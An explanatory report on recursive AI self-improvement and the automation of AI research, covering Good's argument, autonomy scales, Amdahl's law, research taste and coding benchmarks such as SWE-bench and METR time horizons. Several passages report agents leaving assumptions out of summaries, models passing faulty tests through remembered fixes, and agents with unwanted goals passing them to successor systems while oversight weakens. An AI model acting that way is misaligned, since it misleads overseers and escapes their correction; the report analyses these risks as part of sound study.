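# Software engineering and machine-learning research ability as early indicators of recursive AI self-improvement

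## What is recursive self-improvement, and why watch the automation of AI research?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve AI systems, and the improved systems are better at making the next improvement. The idea dates from the 1960s, when no machine could take part in such work, and it remained futuristic for decades. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, says this has changed because the leading systems can now program, do mathematics and research, use tools, and work coherently over long periods.

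"Recursive self-improvement" has a strong and a weak sense, which people often conflate. In the strong sense, an AI system designs and builds its own successor with no person involved. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use this sense in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and say that no system has done this yet. In the weak sense, AI makes AI companies more productive, and the speed-up compounds. Someone can accept the weak claim while rejecting the strong one. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) traces the vocabulary through nearly thirty publications since 1965 and quotes Clark's labels for the strong and weak senses, "maximalist" and "prosaic".

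### One cycle of AI research

A modern AI model is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers train the model by having computers adjust these numbers step by step until its outputs fit a body of data or score well on set tasks. Much of AI research consists of finding changes to this procedure that produce a better model.

Suppose a researcher suspects that adding worked proofs to the training data would make a model reason better. She designs an experiment to test this. An engineer writes the code to prepare the data and train two small models, one with the proofs and one without. They run the experiment, fix any crashes, compare the results, and check whether a bug could explain the difference. A gain in a small model can disappear in a bigger one, so they repeat the test at a larger size. If the change still helps, the company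 includes it, along with many others, in the large training run that produces the next model.

The cycle has four main inputs: people, experiment compute, training compute and data. People supply ideas, code and judgement. Compute is the processing power of specialised chips. Experiment compute is used for the trials and training compute for the large run, and a company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them between the two. Data is what the model learns from.

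*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It divides the work people do in AI research between two jobs, as most leading companies do. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide how to allocate compute. Research engineers write and debug code, monitor runs, find efficiency gains, and build datasets and simulated environments.

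AI can do some of this labour directly, usually as an agent, which is a model that runs in a loop with tools so that it can write code, execute it and act on the results. AI also supplies data. Models already filter training text and grade answers at massive scale, and one company employee told the workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new training environments, far more than he could have built alone. Agents can't make more chips, though better code gets more out of the ones a company has.

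After the large training run ends, the company has to finish the model, test it and give it to its researchers. The model then works as an agent in the next round, which closes the loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the length of this lag as one of the quantities that govern the loop.

### Good's argument

The classic statement comes from Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Irving John Good was a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, and his reasoning takes only a few lines:

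1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every human being at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Many quotations omit the proviso that ends his sentence, which requires that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", in the version that appears in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* Despite this proviso, his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Writers cite the paper with dates from 1964 to 1966. Good based it on talks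 he gave in 1962 and 1963 and finished the text in May 1964, according to his own note in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument in three steps so that a critic can see which one to attack. The first is that there will be AI of at least human level. The second is that, if so, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person. The third is that, if that happens, there will soon be AI as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers qualifies each step with "absent defeaters", meaning unless disasters, a lack of will, or deliberate prevention stop intelligent systems from using their capacities.

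Good's argument depends most on its last step, which assumes what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If they don't, each machine might still design a better one, but each improvement could be half as large as the one before. Intelligence would then keep rising forever, but the total gain would never exceed twice the first improvement. Good overlooks this possibility when he says that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

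The argument also doesn't establish how fast improvement would happen. Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which AI designs faster processors and then runs on them, so that it designs the next ones sooner. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next one year and the next six months, infinitely many doublings would in theory fit into four years, though physical limits would end the process earlier. The dates people predicted from such reasoning have also proved wrong. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", predicted in 1996 that the singularity would come by 2021, but he had stopped endorsing that estimate by the time Chalmers wrote.

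Good's argument starts from a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual task. The present concern starts much earlier, with systems that can do some of the work of AI research but fall short at the rest, and his argument does not cover them.

### Assistance, automation and recursion

AI can assist with AI research without automating any of it, and even extensive automation does not necessarily lead to recursive self-improvement. If a researcher asks a model why her code crashed and then fixes the code herself, AI has assisted her. If she gives an agent an entire experiment to run and gets back a table of results, AI has automated a task. Recursive self-improvement occurs only if the findings are used to build a new model and that model is better at finding the next improvement.

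The boundary between assistance and automation is blurry in practice, and Toner and colleagues count any use of AI that speeds up AI research as automation. Recursion is easier to distinguish. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next change. A chatbot that stores notes about its users under a fixed rule doesn't meet this criterion, because the notes help it serve users better but don't make it better at improving itself.

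*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey about robots, turns this into a measurement that would serve for other AI as well. Take a starting system x₀, an improvement procedure φ, a fixed budget, and a set of test tasks held back from the procedure. Run the procedure and note the gain:

G(φ) = (score of the system after φ) − (score of x₀)

Then revise the procedure to φ′, start again from the same x₀ with the same budget, and compare, where E is the average over many runs:

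ΔG = E[G(φ′) − G(φ)]

A positive ΔG means that the revised procedure produces a better system than the original does from the same starting point. That alone is weak evidence of recursive self-improvement. ΔG can be positive even when both procedures make the system worse, so the revised one must also improve it. And if human engineers wrote φ′, the result demonstrates good engineering but not recursion.

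In a commercial laboratory, φ is the whole research operation, including staff, and nobody can repeat a year of its work from the same starting point with an older model. Clean evidence of recursion therefore comes mostly from small systems. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes one, A-Evolve-Training, which worked on a language model with 30 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Over four rounds, it tried different training techniques and used the results to change how it approached later experiments. The model's test scores rose modestly. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Wen and colleagues (2026) judge that systems retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones, but that no study yet establishes self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

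### Degrees of autonomy

Several groups have tried to define stages between a helpful tool and a self-directing system. Duan, Liu, Tang and colleagues proposed a five-level scale in *The Last AI Built by Humans*, another preprint without peer review, posted on 10 September 2026. At the lowest level, people lead the development and the AI carries out improvements. According to Live Science, systems at higher levels increasingly identify their own weaknesses and decide how to address them. At Level 5, they improve their own process of improvement. Developers have started to place their own work on the scale. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on reusable skills for robots, claims the first three levels for its system but explicitly does not claim the fifth.

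A single automation level for a whole laboratory would hide large differences between tasks. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the technical paper for an open model for mathematics and search, shows this with its own five-level rubric. At Level 4, AI plans, executes and iterates within goals that people set, and at Level 5 it also picks the research objectives. Nine core contributors each rated 11 kinds of task in AI development. Experimentation and deployment reached Level 4, while the design of model architectures and learning algorithms was at Level 2 and never exceeded Level 3. These ratings are nine people's opinions of work they know first-hand, and they describe only autonomy, not quality or speed. Still, it is plausible that the agents ran the experiments while people decided what the model should be.

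In the RAND Corporation paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that several leading laboratories say AI generates most of their new code. They also find that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors. Laboratories publish little about this use of AI, so that finding may not hold for undisclosed systems.

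There may be no visible moment when AI reaches the top level. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, told Live Science that the preprint describes a gradual handover of responsibility, so there may never be an obvious last model that humans built.

### Why this ability gets watched before others

The main reason for singling out AI research ability is that a model that has it could make the next models better at everything, including chemistry and cyberattack, whereas a model that is good at chemistry mainly helps chemists.

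People disagree about how far this leverage extends beyond AI research. Some participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe thought it obvious that an AI able to do AI research would do well at most other things. Others expected it to need costly new data for each field. The answer depends partly on sample efficiency, meaning how little data a system needs to learn a new task, and partly on how much a field relies on physical trial and error, such as drug trials, which can't be rushed. If the cautious participants are right, AI companies could automate their own work well before AI has much effect on the rest of the economy, giving governments time to respond.

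They would have to know that the interval had begun. Companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them, so outsiders cannot see the first effects of better AI research. Faster progress could also widen the gap between the best internal model and the best public one. Toner and colleagues call the result a potential "major strategic surprise", in which progress accelerates greatly inside a company with few outward signs until its systems begin to operate outside and suddenly have a very large impact. The participants differed widely on how likely this is, but they broadly agreed that it is possible and warrants preparation now.

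Automating AI research also weakens oversight, in two ways that reinforce each other. As AI does more of the research, people follow less of it. Researchers already struggle to understand fully what current systems produce, and competition gives each company a reason to hand over more work and review it less. Faster progress also leaves less time to notice a dangerous ability or a flaw in a model's behaviour before the next model arrives.

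A research agent is itself a security problem because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, it has an insider's access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who compromised the agent could subtly influence the systems it helps to build. An agent that had picked up unwanted goals in training could also use its position to pass them on to those systems, though the workshop report calls this possibility more speculative.

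None of this makes faster AI research bad in itself. Favaro and Clark worry about this trend, but they also expect it to bring large benefits for science and healthcare.

### Why code and experiments serve as early signs

Skill at software engineering and machine-learning experiments is more direct evidence of AI's research ability than skill at chess or law exams, because these tasks are part of AI research itself. Engineers at AI companies spend their days writing, running and repairing code, so a model that can do this in an unfamiliar codebase can already take over part of their job.

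Researchers can also score the work using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking them. Code suits benchmarks because a computer can often mark it. SWE-bench, a standard test of software engineering, gives a model a real codebase and bug report, and the model's change has to pass the project's own tests. Models saturate a benchmark when they score close to 100 per cent, after which their scores are too similar to distinguish them. To follow progress beyond that point, the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

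The third advantage is that benchmark results tend to come before changes in the workplace, because a model has to be able to do a task before a company can hand it over. Toner and colleagues arrange the tasks of AI research on a ladder, from engineering at the bottom, through running experiments and having ideas, to setting strategy at the top. Full automation requires AI that can set strategy, and data on that ability may arrive only shortly before full automation does. Their workaround is to measure how long AI takes to get from each lower rung to the next.

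Tasks that a computer can mark have to be well defined, whereas much research has vague goals, requires a lot of context, involves other people, and has no agreed test of success. Automatic marking also helps with training. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, attributes many recent gains in code and mathematics to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method that rewards a model for answers that a program can check. If he is right, code scores rise fastest because code is easy to check. A high score is good evidence that a model can do well-defined tasks, but much weaker evidence that it has the judgement needed for less defined research.

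### What the sceptics dispute

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AI systems producing better and better AI on their own is nonsense. He points out that programs that refine themselves in response to feedback, such as those used in evolutionary computation, have existed for decades without causing an intelligence explosion. He argues that a system capable of recursive self-improvement would also have to enhance its own training and hardware, then test the result exhaustively in the real world.

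The point about hardware and testing is a strong objection to the idea of a program that rewrites itself overnight, but a weaker one to the more ordinary version of self-improvement. A company can improve its training methods for some time on the chips it owns, with its staff doing the testing, and agents can speed up that work without running a chip factory. How far software could improve on a fixed stock of chips is an open question, and a harder one than Bentley implies.

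Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. Today's agents run as many copies of one trained model, and he compares a closed loop of them to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, where the signal degrades into noise without new input. He draws on *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), which holds that every improvement loop assumes some signal can replace human judgement. A passing test can be that signal in code, but open research has no obvious equivalent. He also cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which agents took on research questions from unpublished papers. They managed the engineering but failed at the research, partly because they kept using approaches that had clearly stopped working.

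The question of what "self" means is easy to answer. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says it means only that the process acts on itself, with no philosophical implications, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the thing that improves as a whole research arrangement of agents, people, automated evaluators and computers. These definitions don't resolve Salvaggio's deeper worry. If people are part of the arrangement, they can supply the fresh ideas and corrections that keep it from degenerating, but its pace then depends on how fast they can do so.

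Favaro and Clark reply that partial automation would matter even if AI never acquired research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth the effort. They argue that breakthrough ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If people keep only the few per cent of the work that involves setting direction, each can steer far more of the rest.

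The reply is partly right. If people still did a twentieth of the work at their old pace and agents did the rest instantly, research would run twenty times faster. That would be an enormous change, but research could not speed up any further while people's share and pace stayed the same. The compounding acceleration that Favaro and Clark infer needs something more, such as a human share that keeps shrinking. Anthropic also sells the systems in question, which is a reason to treat its account of them with some caution.

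The workshop participants could not agree on how the automation of AI research would unfold. The human share of the work might shrink until it no longer slowed progress. A few tasks that are hard to automate might permanently limit the pace, or people might keep finding new kinds of work that AI could not yet do. AI might even take over nearly all of the research, and progress might still stall because each further gain took more effort than the one before. Toner and colleagues found that both optimists and pessimists about speed could explain away evidence against their views. When an agent fumbled with a mouse and keyboard, pessimists could see a limit on its general intelligence, while optimists could blame poor software tools that would soon improve. Similarly, some saw a growing share of automated tasks as momentum, while others saw a sign that AI was automating the easy tasks first.

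## Which abilities would AI need to take over AI research?

An AI system that took over AI research would have to write and maintain code, speed up the low-level code that runs on chips, run and debug experiments, interpret the results, choose what to try next, keep a project on course for weeks, and report truthfully what happened. Researchers spend much more time on some of these than on others, and some that take little time are the hardest to check.

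### How researchers divide up their own work

*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) is an early Epoch AI study of how AI researchers spend their time, based on interviews with eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities. Coming up with a hypothesis seemed quick compared with implementing it. All eight said engineering and debugging took a lot of time, and this remained true as they became more senior and took on more planning. They disagreed about how soon AI would do this work. Two expected agents to build and run experiments from plain-language descriptions within five years, two expected only modest help, and the other four were in between.

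These forecasts come from interviews held before agents could work for hours unaided, but a later study found a similar division of labour. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI becomes very good first at coding and then at research. Researchers at the leading companies mostly thought the path was clear, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The sample wasn't random (the team invited 182 people), and some participants had already published on the subject.

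Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks, but its tasks for computer scientists are too vague to show what AI can do in a laboratory. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a replacement with more than sixty tasks in six categories. One group of tasks, for example, covers watching a training run and fixing problems as they emerge. Each task has a rating from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The team tried to split any task whose parts AI might automate at very different times. They compiled the list from published work and brainstorming, and acknowledge that the ratings are subjective.

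### Writing code and making it fast

Automation could save the most time in writing and maintaining code. Tests can show whether code works. It is harder to judge whether another engineer can understand it and build on it, and the effects of getting this wrong may not appear for months. Many staff at Anthropic thought that Claude's code was worse than human code by this second standard in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026, though not all agreed.

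Low-level code controls how a chip carries out the arithmetic of training. Making it faster lets the same chips run more experiments, which helps all the other research. Improvements are also unusually easy to check, by timing the new version and confirming that its output is still correct. This makes low-level code a good target for agents, and Claude Mythos Preview already far exceeds skilled people on Anthropic's test of speeding up training code. Design is harder, and timing the code can't measure it. One of Owen's participants described the search for an abstraction that captures what researchers want to do while respecting how the hardware works.

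### Running experiments and interpreting them

Another of Owen's participants raised the problem of code that runs without any error but produces mathematically wrong results. This is worse than a crash, because a crash is obvious. One participant estimated that debugging takes up about 70 per cent of coding time, if it includes everything after the first failure.

Interpreting results takes less time, but mistakes can do more damage. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to implement a method from a paper, and the agent reports that it failed. One of Owen's participants asked whether to conclude that the method doesn't work or that the agent made a mistake. If the researcher wrongly blames the method, her company may drop a good idea for years. If she trusts a false success, the company may build a useless change into an expensive training run. She can repeat the experiment, remove one change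 at a time or try it at a larger scale, but these checks all use compute, and she has no known correct answer to compare the results with.

### Choosing experiments and planning over weeks

*TastyBench*, a proposal for measuring research taste in language models, divides it into strategic taste, which is choosing the problem, and tactical taste, which is designing the experiments and interpreting ambiguous results. *My research process*, a researcher's guide to developing such judgement, says that taste matters most when feedback is slow and there are many possible directions. These conditions also make taste hard to check, because a researcher who picks the wrong problem may not find out for months and never learns what the alternative would have produced.

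Research taste matters a lot because it affects the value of every experiment. *TastyBench* describes it as a multiplier on compute efficiency. If one team's experiments are on average twice as informative as another's, the first team can learn as much with half the chips.

Planning over weeks means keeping track of the goal, the budget and what has already failed, and abandoning an approach when the evidence suggests it won't work. This ability may matter less than it seems, because many of an AI researcher's tasks would take a person only a few hours, as Jack Clark argues in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). If he is right, agents could do most of the tasks while a person managed the project. But someone would still have to decide what the tasks are. One of Owen's participants gave the example of a model that scores 75 per cent on a test and needs to reach 80, with no instructions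 for getting there. It is easy to check whether the model reached 80, but much harder to tell in the first week whether the plan is good.

### Reporting results truthfully

Truthful reporting takes hardly any time, but all the other abilities depend on it once people stop reading the code and logs themselves. A researcher who supervises twenty agents will mostly read their summaries. These summaries can be false without any intent to deceive. *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research*, one researcher's account of where agents fail, mentions agents that make incorrect assumptions to get around a failure. If an agent leaves such an assumption out of its summary, the result will look sound to the researcher.

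*How close is AI to taking my job* describes how an Epoch AI staff member asked Claude Opus 4.5 to analyse data and write a publishable article about the results. The article looked fine on the surface, but it had enough problems, including factual errors, that he would rather have rewritten it from scratch. One article by one model is weak evidence of how often this happens. But it does show how checking can use up the time an agent saves, since fully checking an analysis means redoing much of it. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* counts independent validation among the central constraints on self-improving systems.

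### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law says how much faster a whole job gets when only part of it speeds up. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors, but it applies to any job with several parts. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose that coding is 40 per cent of the work and AI makes it ten times faster. The other 60 per cent takes as long as before, and coding now takes 4 per cent of the original time:

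1 / (0.6 + 0.04) = 1.56

If coding is 40% of the work and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job is only 1.56 times faster. Even with instant coding, the limit is 1 / 0.6 = 1.67, because the other 60% takes as long as before. Most of the possible benefit comes from the first tenfold improvement, after which coding is only a sixteenth of the remaining work.

The result depends heavily on p, and researchers' estimates of p vary widely. Owen asked his participants about an agent that could replace a given model's attention mechanism with a sparser version, then retrain and test the model. One participant, who had spent at least a month on such variants, said the agent would automate 60 per cent of their time. That would allow a speed-up of at most 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times. Another thought it would save hours or days in a project lasting several months. If it saved five working days out of sixty,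 the project would go 1.09 times as fast.

As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company now also has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

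### What the law leaves out

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed job, but people reorganise their work when part of it takes less of their time. If a researcher who spends 40 per cent of her time coding gets an agent that codes no faster than she does but needs no supervision, each project still takes as long as before. But she can work on the next project while the agent codes, so she finishes 1.67 times as many. She can finish even more by using agents to save time on the other 60 per cent of her work. For example, instead of spending a day deciding which of five designs to test, she can have agents build all five.

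When code takes less effort to write, more work also becomes worth doing. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, and Anthropic gives it as an example of work that wouldn't otherwise have happened. A calculation based on the old workload would miss this gain, but counting it as four years of progress would overstate it. Nobody had thought the fixes worth four years of an engineer's time, so they were probably worth less than that to the company.

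Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects that once a company has vast amounts of AI labour, it can shift to research that needs more labour and less experiment compute. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends heavily on how far labour can substitute for compute.

Reorganisation can also create work, because people have to specify tasks for agents, review their output and track down errors in code that nobody on the team wrote. Some old tasks may disappear. Epoch AI suggests, for example, that AI systems might not need to write memos summarising their findings if they have other ways of communicating. Amdahl's law is therefore a good guide to progress soon after one task gets faster, but a poor one once a laboratory has had a year to adapt.

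### From automated coder to superhuman AI researcher

The AI Futures Project builds the distinction between coding and taste into its forecasts. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a sequence of milestones, each with a definition that imagines putting the AI into a present-day company:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | Replace a project's entire coding staff. With it and no human coders, the project would go as fast as with human coders and no AI. It may use 5 per cent of the project's compute. |
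| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Fully automate AI research. It meets the standard for an automated coder and also supplies as much research taste as the project would have if all its human researchers were as skilled as the best one, using 1 per cent of the compute. |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Exceed the project's best researcher by twice the margin by which that person exceeds the median researcher. |
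| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Exceed the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. |

The group's August 2026 forecast, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), defines an automated coder as an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. Human engineers could still be useful, and the company might prefer to have both. This milestone is less demanding than the "superhuman coder" in the group's earlier work, AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, which had to do coding tasks thirty times faster than the company's best engineer. The superhuman coder didn't need research taste, though two of the forecasters expected it to have at least as much as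 the median researcher at a leading company.

The margins for the superintelligent milestones are in standard deviations, which measure how far someone is from a group's average. If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, a superintelligent AI researcher has to be nine above it. Nobody has ever observed a researcher that far above the median, so nobody knows how much better such a system's experiments would be.

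In the model, automated coding lets a project implement experiments faster, while better research taste makes each experiment more valuable. Once an automated coder exists, further progress in coding matters less because the project runs short of compute for experiments. The time from automated coder to superhuman AI researcher depends mainly on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste already is and how quickly it improves. If taste improves fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, each doubling of AI's contribution to research can take less time than the last, even without more compute or better coding. The group calls this a "taste-only singularity".

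### Is research taste a separate bottleneck?

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published a deliberately simpler model that doesn't distinguish research taste from software engineering. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents this as a limit on what the model can forecast. The model can estimate when AI will automate research, but not how fast AI will improve after that, when superhuman taste might speed up progress further. METR combined the two skills for simplicity, so its model isn't evidence that they are the same.

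The argument for a separate bottleneck is that good ideas are rare. A doctoral student told Field and colleagues that most research ideas are mediocre and a few have a very large impact. Experts with decades of experience struggle to identify those few, and machine-learning models tend to learn what is typical of their data, not what is exceptional. Two of the 25 participants thought the real difficulty was validating ideas, since AI can already generate plenty but struggles to tell good ones from bad.

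One reply is that an agent with poor taste can try more things. *You can't skip exploration*, an essay on how research works, says that output depends on how many experiments people run, how much they learn from each, and how well they choose them. A large enough increase in the number of experiments might compensate for poor choices. Suppose one in ten of an expert's ideas works, compared with one in a hundred of an agent's. On average, the expert needs ten attempts to find a success and the agent needs a hundred. The agent's 90 extra attempts would cost $1,800 at $20 each, a trivial sum for a company, but $90 million at $1 million each.

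An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows what AI agents can do when trials are inexpensive. A group of Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed all of the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. One of Owen's participants also said that some training methods fail on small models and work only on very large ones. An agent that relied on inexpensive trials would discard these methods. Trial and error can therefore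 largely replace tactical taste where a reliable score exists, but it is a poor substitute for strategic taste.

Another possibility is to train models to recognise good ideas from how past ideas turned out. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), a model reads descriptions of two research ideas and predicts which will do better on a set of benchmarks. Researchers can check the answer by implementing both. The paper hypothesises that models could beat human experts at this, because people develop intuition slowly through experience, while a model can absorb the results of a great many papers. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained in this way matched or beat leading general-purpose models. However, its dataset covers only language-processing benchmarks, and it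 doesn't show how well the method picks ideas in a working research process. A model trained this way also predicts only which idea will score higher, so a laboratory would still have to judge whether that score is worth pursuing.

Where no such score exists, researchers can compare a model's judgement with that of experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) does this by asking models which proposal experienced researchers prefer in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models did worse than the experts. Even a perfect score would only show that a model agrees with experts, who can be wrong.

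Anthropic has some evidence that tactical taste is improving. It took 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's step was better. It preferred the model's step 51 per cent of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64 per cent for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a poor decision, a score above 50 per cent doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than the researchers. The improvement over five months is more informative, though it depends on one Claude model's judgement of another.

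The most direct evidence on the other side comes from Zhong and colleagues, who gave agents the research literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI and had them write over 90,000 proposals. They compared these with the papers that people published in the first eight months of 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18 per cent as well as the papers matched one another. Agents often found the problems that people were working on but rarely the concrete approaches. Using up to 17 times as many agents didn't close the gap, which suggests that generating more ideas isn't enough. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the unmatched ones the lowest ratings, so these don't seem to have been overlooked opportunities.

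Some of this gap may have little to do with taste, because people writing in 2026 could react to that year's models and to each other's work, while the agents had only the earlier literature. Newer models also didn't always score higher. In the machine-learning systems area, when agents could see one another's earlier proposals, Llama 4 Scout from April 2025 scored 5.95 per cent on matching ideas, compared with 2.32 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from July 2026. Either taste doesn't improve along with other abilities or the benchmark measures something else. Several of the six models are also small and cheap, so the results may not apply to the best systems.

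Models seem able to learn tactical taste, at least where they get quick and reliable feedback. There is much less evidence about strategic taste, and better benchmarks may not settle whether models can learn it. It would be more useful to know which changes in a company's latest model came from ideas that an AI proposed, but Sarma and colleagues found that leading laboratories don't systematically report this.

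## What do tests of software engineering show?

Researchers know far more about how well AI writes code than about its research taste. SWE-bench measures the share of real bugs that a model can fix, while METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. Scores on both have risen so quickly that the tests have become unreliable.

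### SWE-bench and its successors

Each SWE-bench problem is based on a bug that someone reported and a developer fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the bug report and a copy of the code from just before the fix, then has to find and fix the bug. It gets credit only if the edited code passes every one of a set of tests that the model hasn't seen. Some of these tests fail on the original code and pass only if the bug is gone. Others passed on the original code and should still pass unless the model has broken something else.

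When the benchmark came out in October 2023, the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96 per cent of the problems. Some problems were unfair because their tests checked for things that were not in the bug report. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced a cleaner set of 500 problems, each reviewed by three software engineers. By February 2026 the best score on this set was 80.9 per cent, but it had risen by only six percentage points in the previous six months.

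This slowdown could mean that models were reaching their limits or that the remaining problems were faulty. To find out, engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. About 82 of the 500 problems are therefore faulty, and a model that solved all the others would score about 84 per cent, not much more than the best model had already achieved.

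Models had also seen some of the answers, because the projects are public and AI companies train on public code. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all recall details of particular problems or their fixes, sometimes word for word. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes the project's later history during a test so that a model can't look up the fix, but the model may still remember it from training. A model that remembers the fix can also pass a faulty test by using the arbitrary name that the test expects. A score well above 84 per cent would therefore be hard to explain by skill alone.

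OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Epoch AI now rates the Verified set "Flawed". The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. But in July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of those tasks were broken too, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

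The faults in SWE-bench Pro can raise or lower scores. Some tests reject correct solutions, while others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. If only 70 per cent of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3 per cent must have passed some broken ones. But broken tasks can account for at most 30 points of the 57-point rise, so models must have improved at the sound ones as well, though these scores don't show exactly how much.

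### How METR measures a time horizon

A percentage score says little about how difficult the solved problems were. METR measures difficulty by how long the work takes a person. Most of its tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can mark all of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. **Time skilled people on each task.** METR hires professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the model. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an estimate.
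2. **Run the model.** The model attempts each task six times as an agent. People check suspicious runs for cheating, which normally counts as failure.
3. **Fit a curve.** METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's results. The curve gives the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

4. **Read off the 50 per cent point.** When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon.

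The other number in the formula, β, determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of task length, each doubling changes the exponent by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight.

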